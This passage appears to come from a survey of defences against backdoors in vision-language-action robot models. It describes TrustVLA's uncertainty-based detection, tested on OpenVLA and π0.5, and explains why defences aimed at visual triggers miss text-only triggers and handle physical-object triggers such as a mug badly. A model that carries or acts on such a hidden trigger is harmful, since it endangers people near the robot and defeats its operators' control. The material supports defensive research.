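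*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's uncertainty about each small piece of its input at each layer of the network. The researchers tested this defence on OpenVLA, an open model, with tasks from the LIBERO robot benchmark, and on another model, π0.5. They also report that it reduced successful attacks and preserved performance on clean tasks. Several researchers worked on both Bera and TrustVLA, so the two papers' results are not fully independent.

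Bera and TrustVLA both target visual triggers. Removing a visual trigger from the image could stop the attack, but a trigger made only of words would not appear in the image. Triggers that are physical objects, as in an attack that *TMT* cites, are also difficult. If the trigger is a mug on the table, a defence that erases the mug from the image may stop the backdoor but make the robot knock the mug over.
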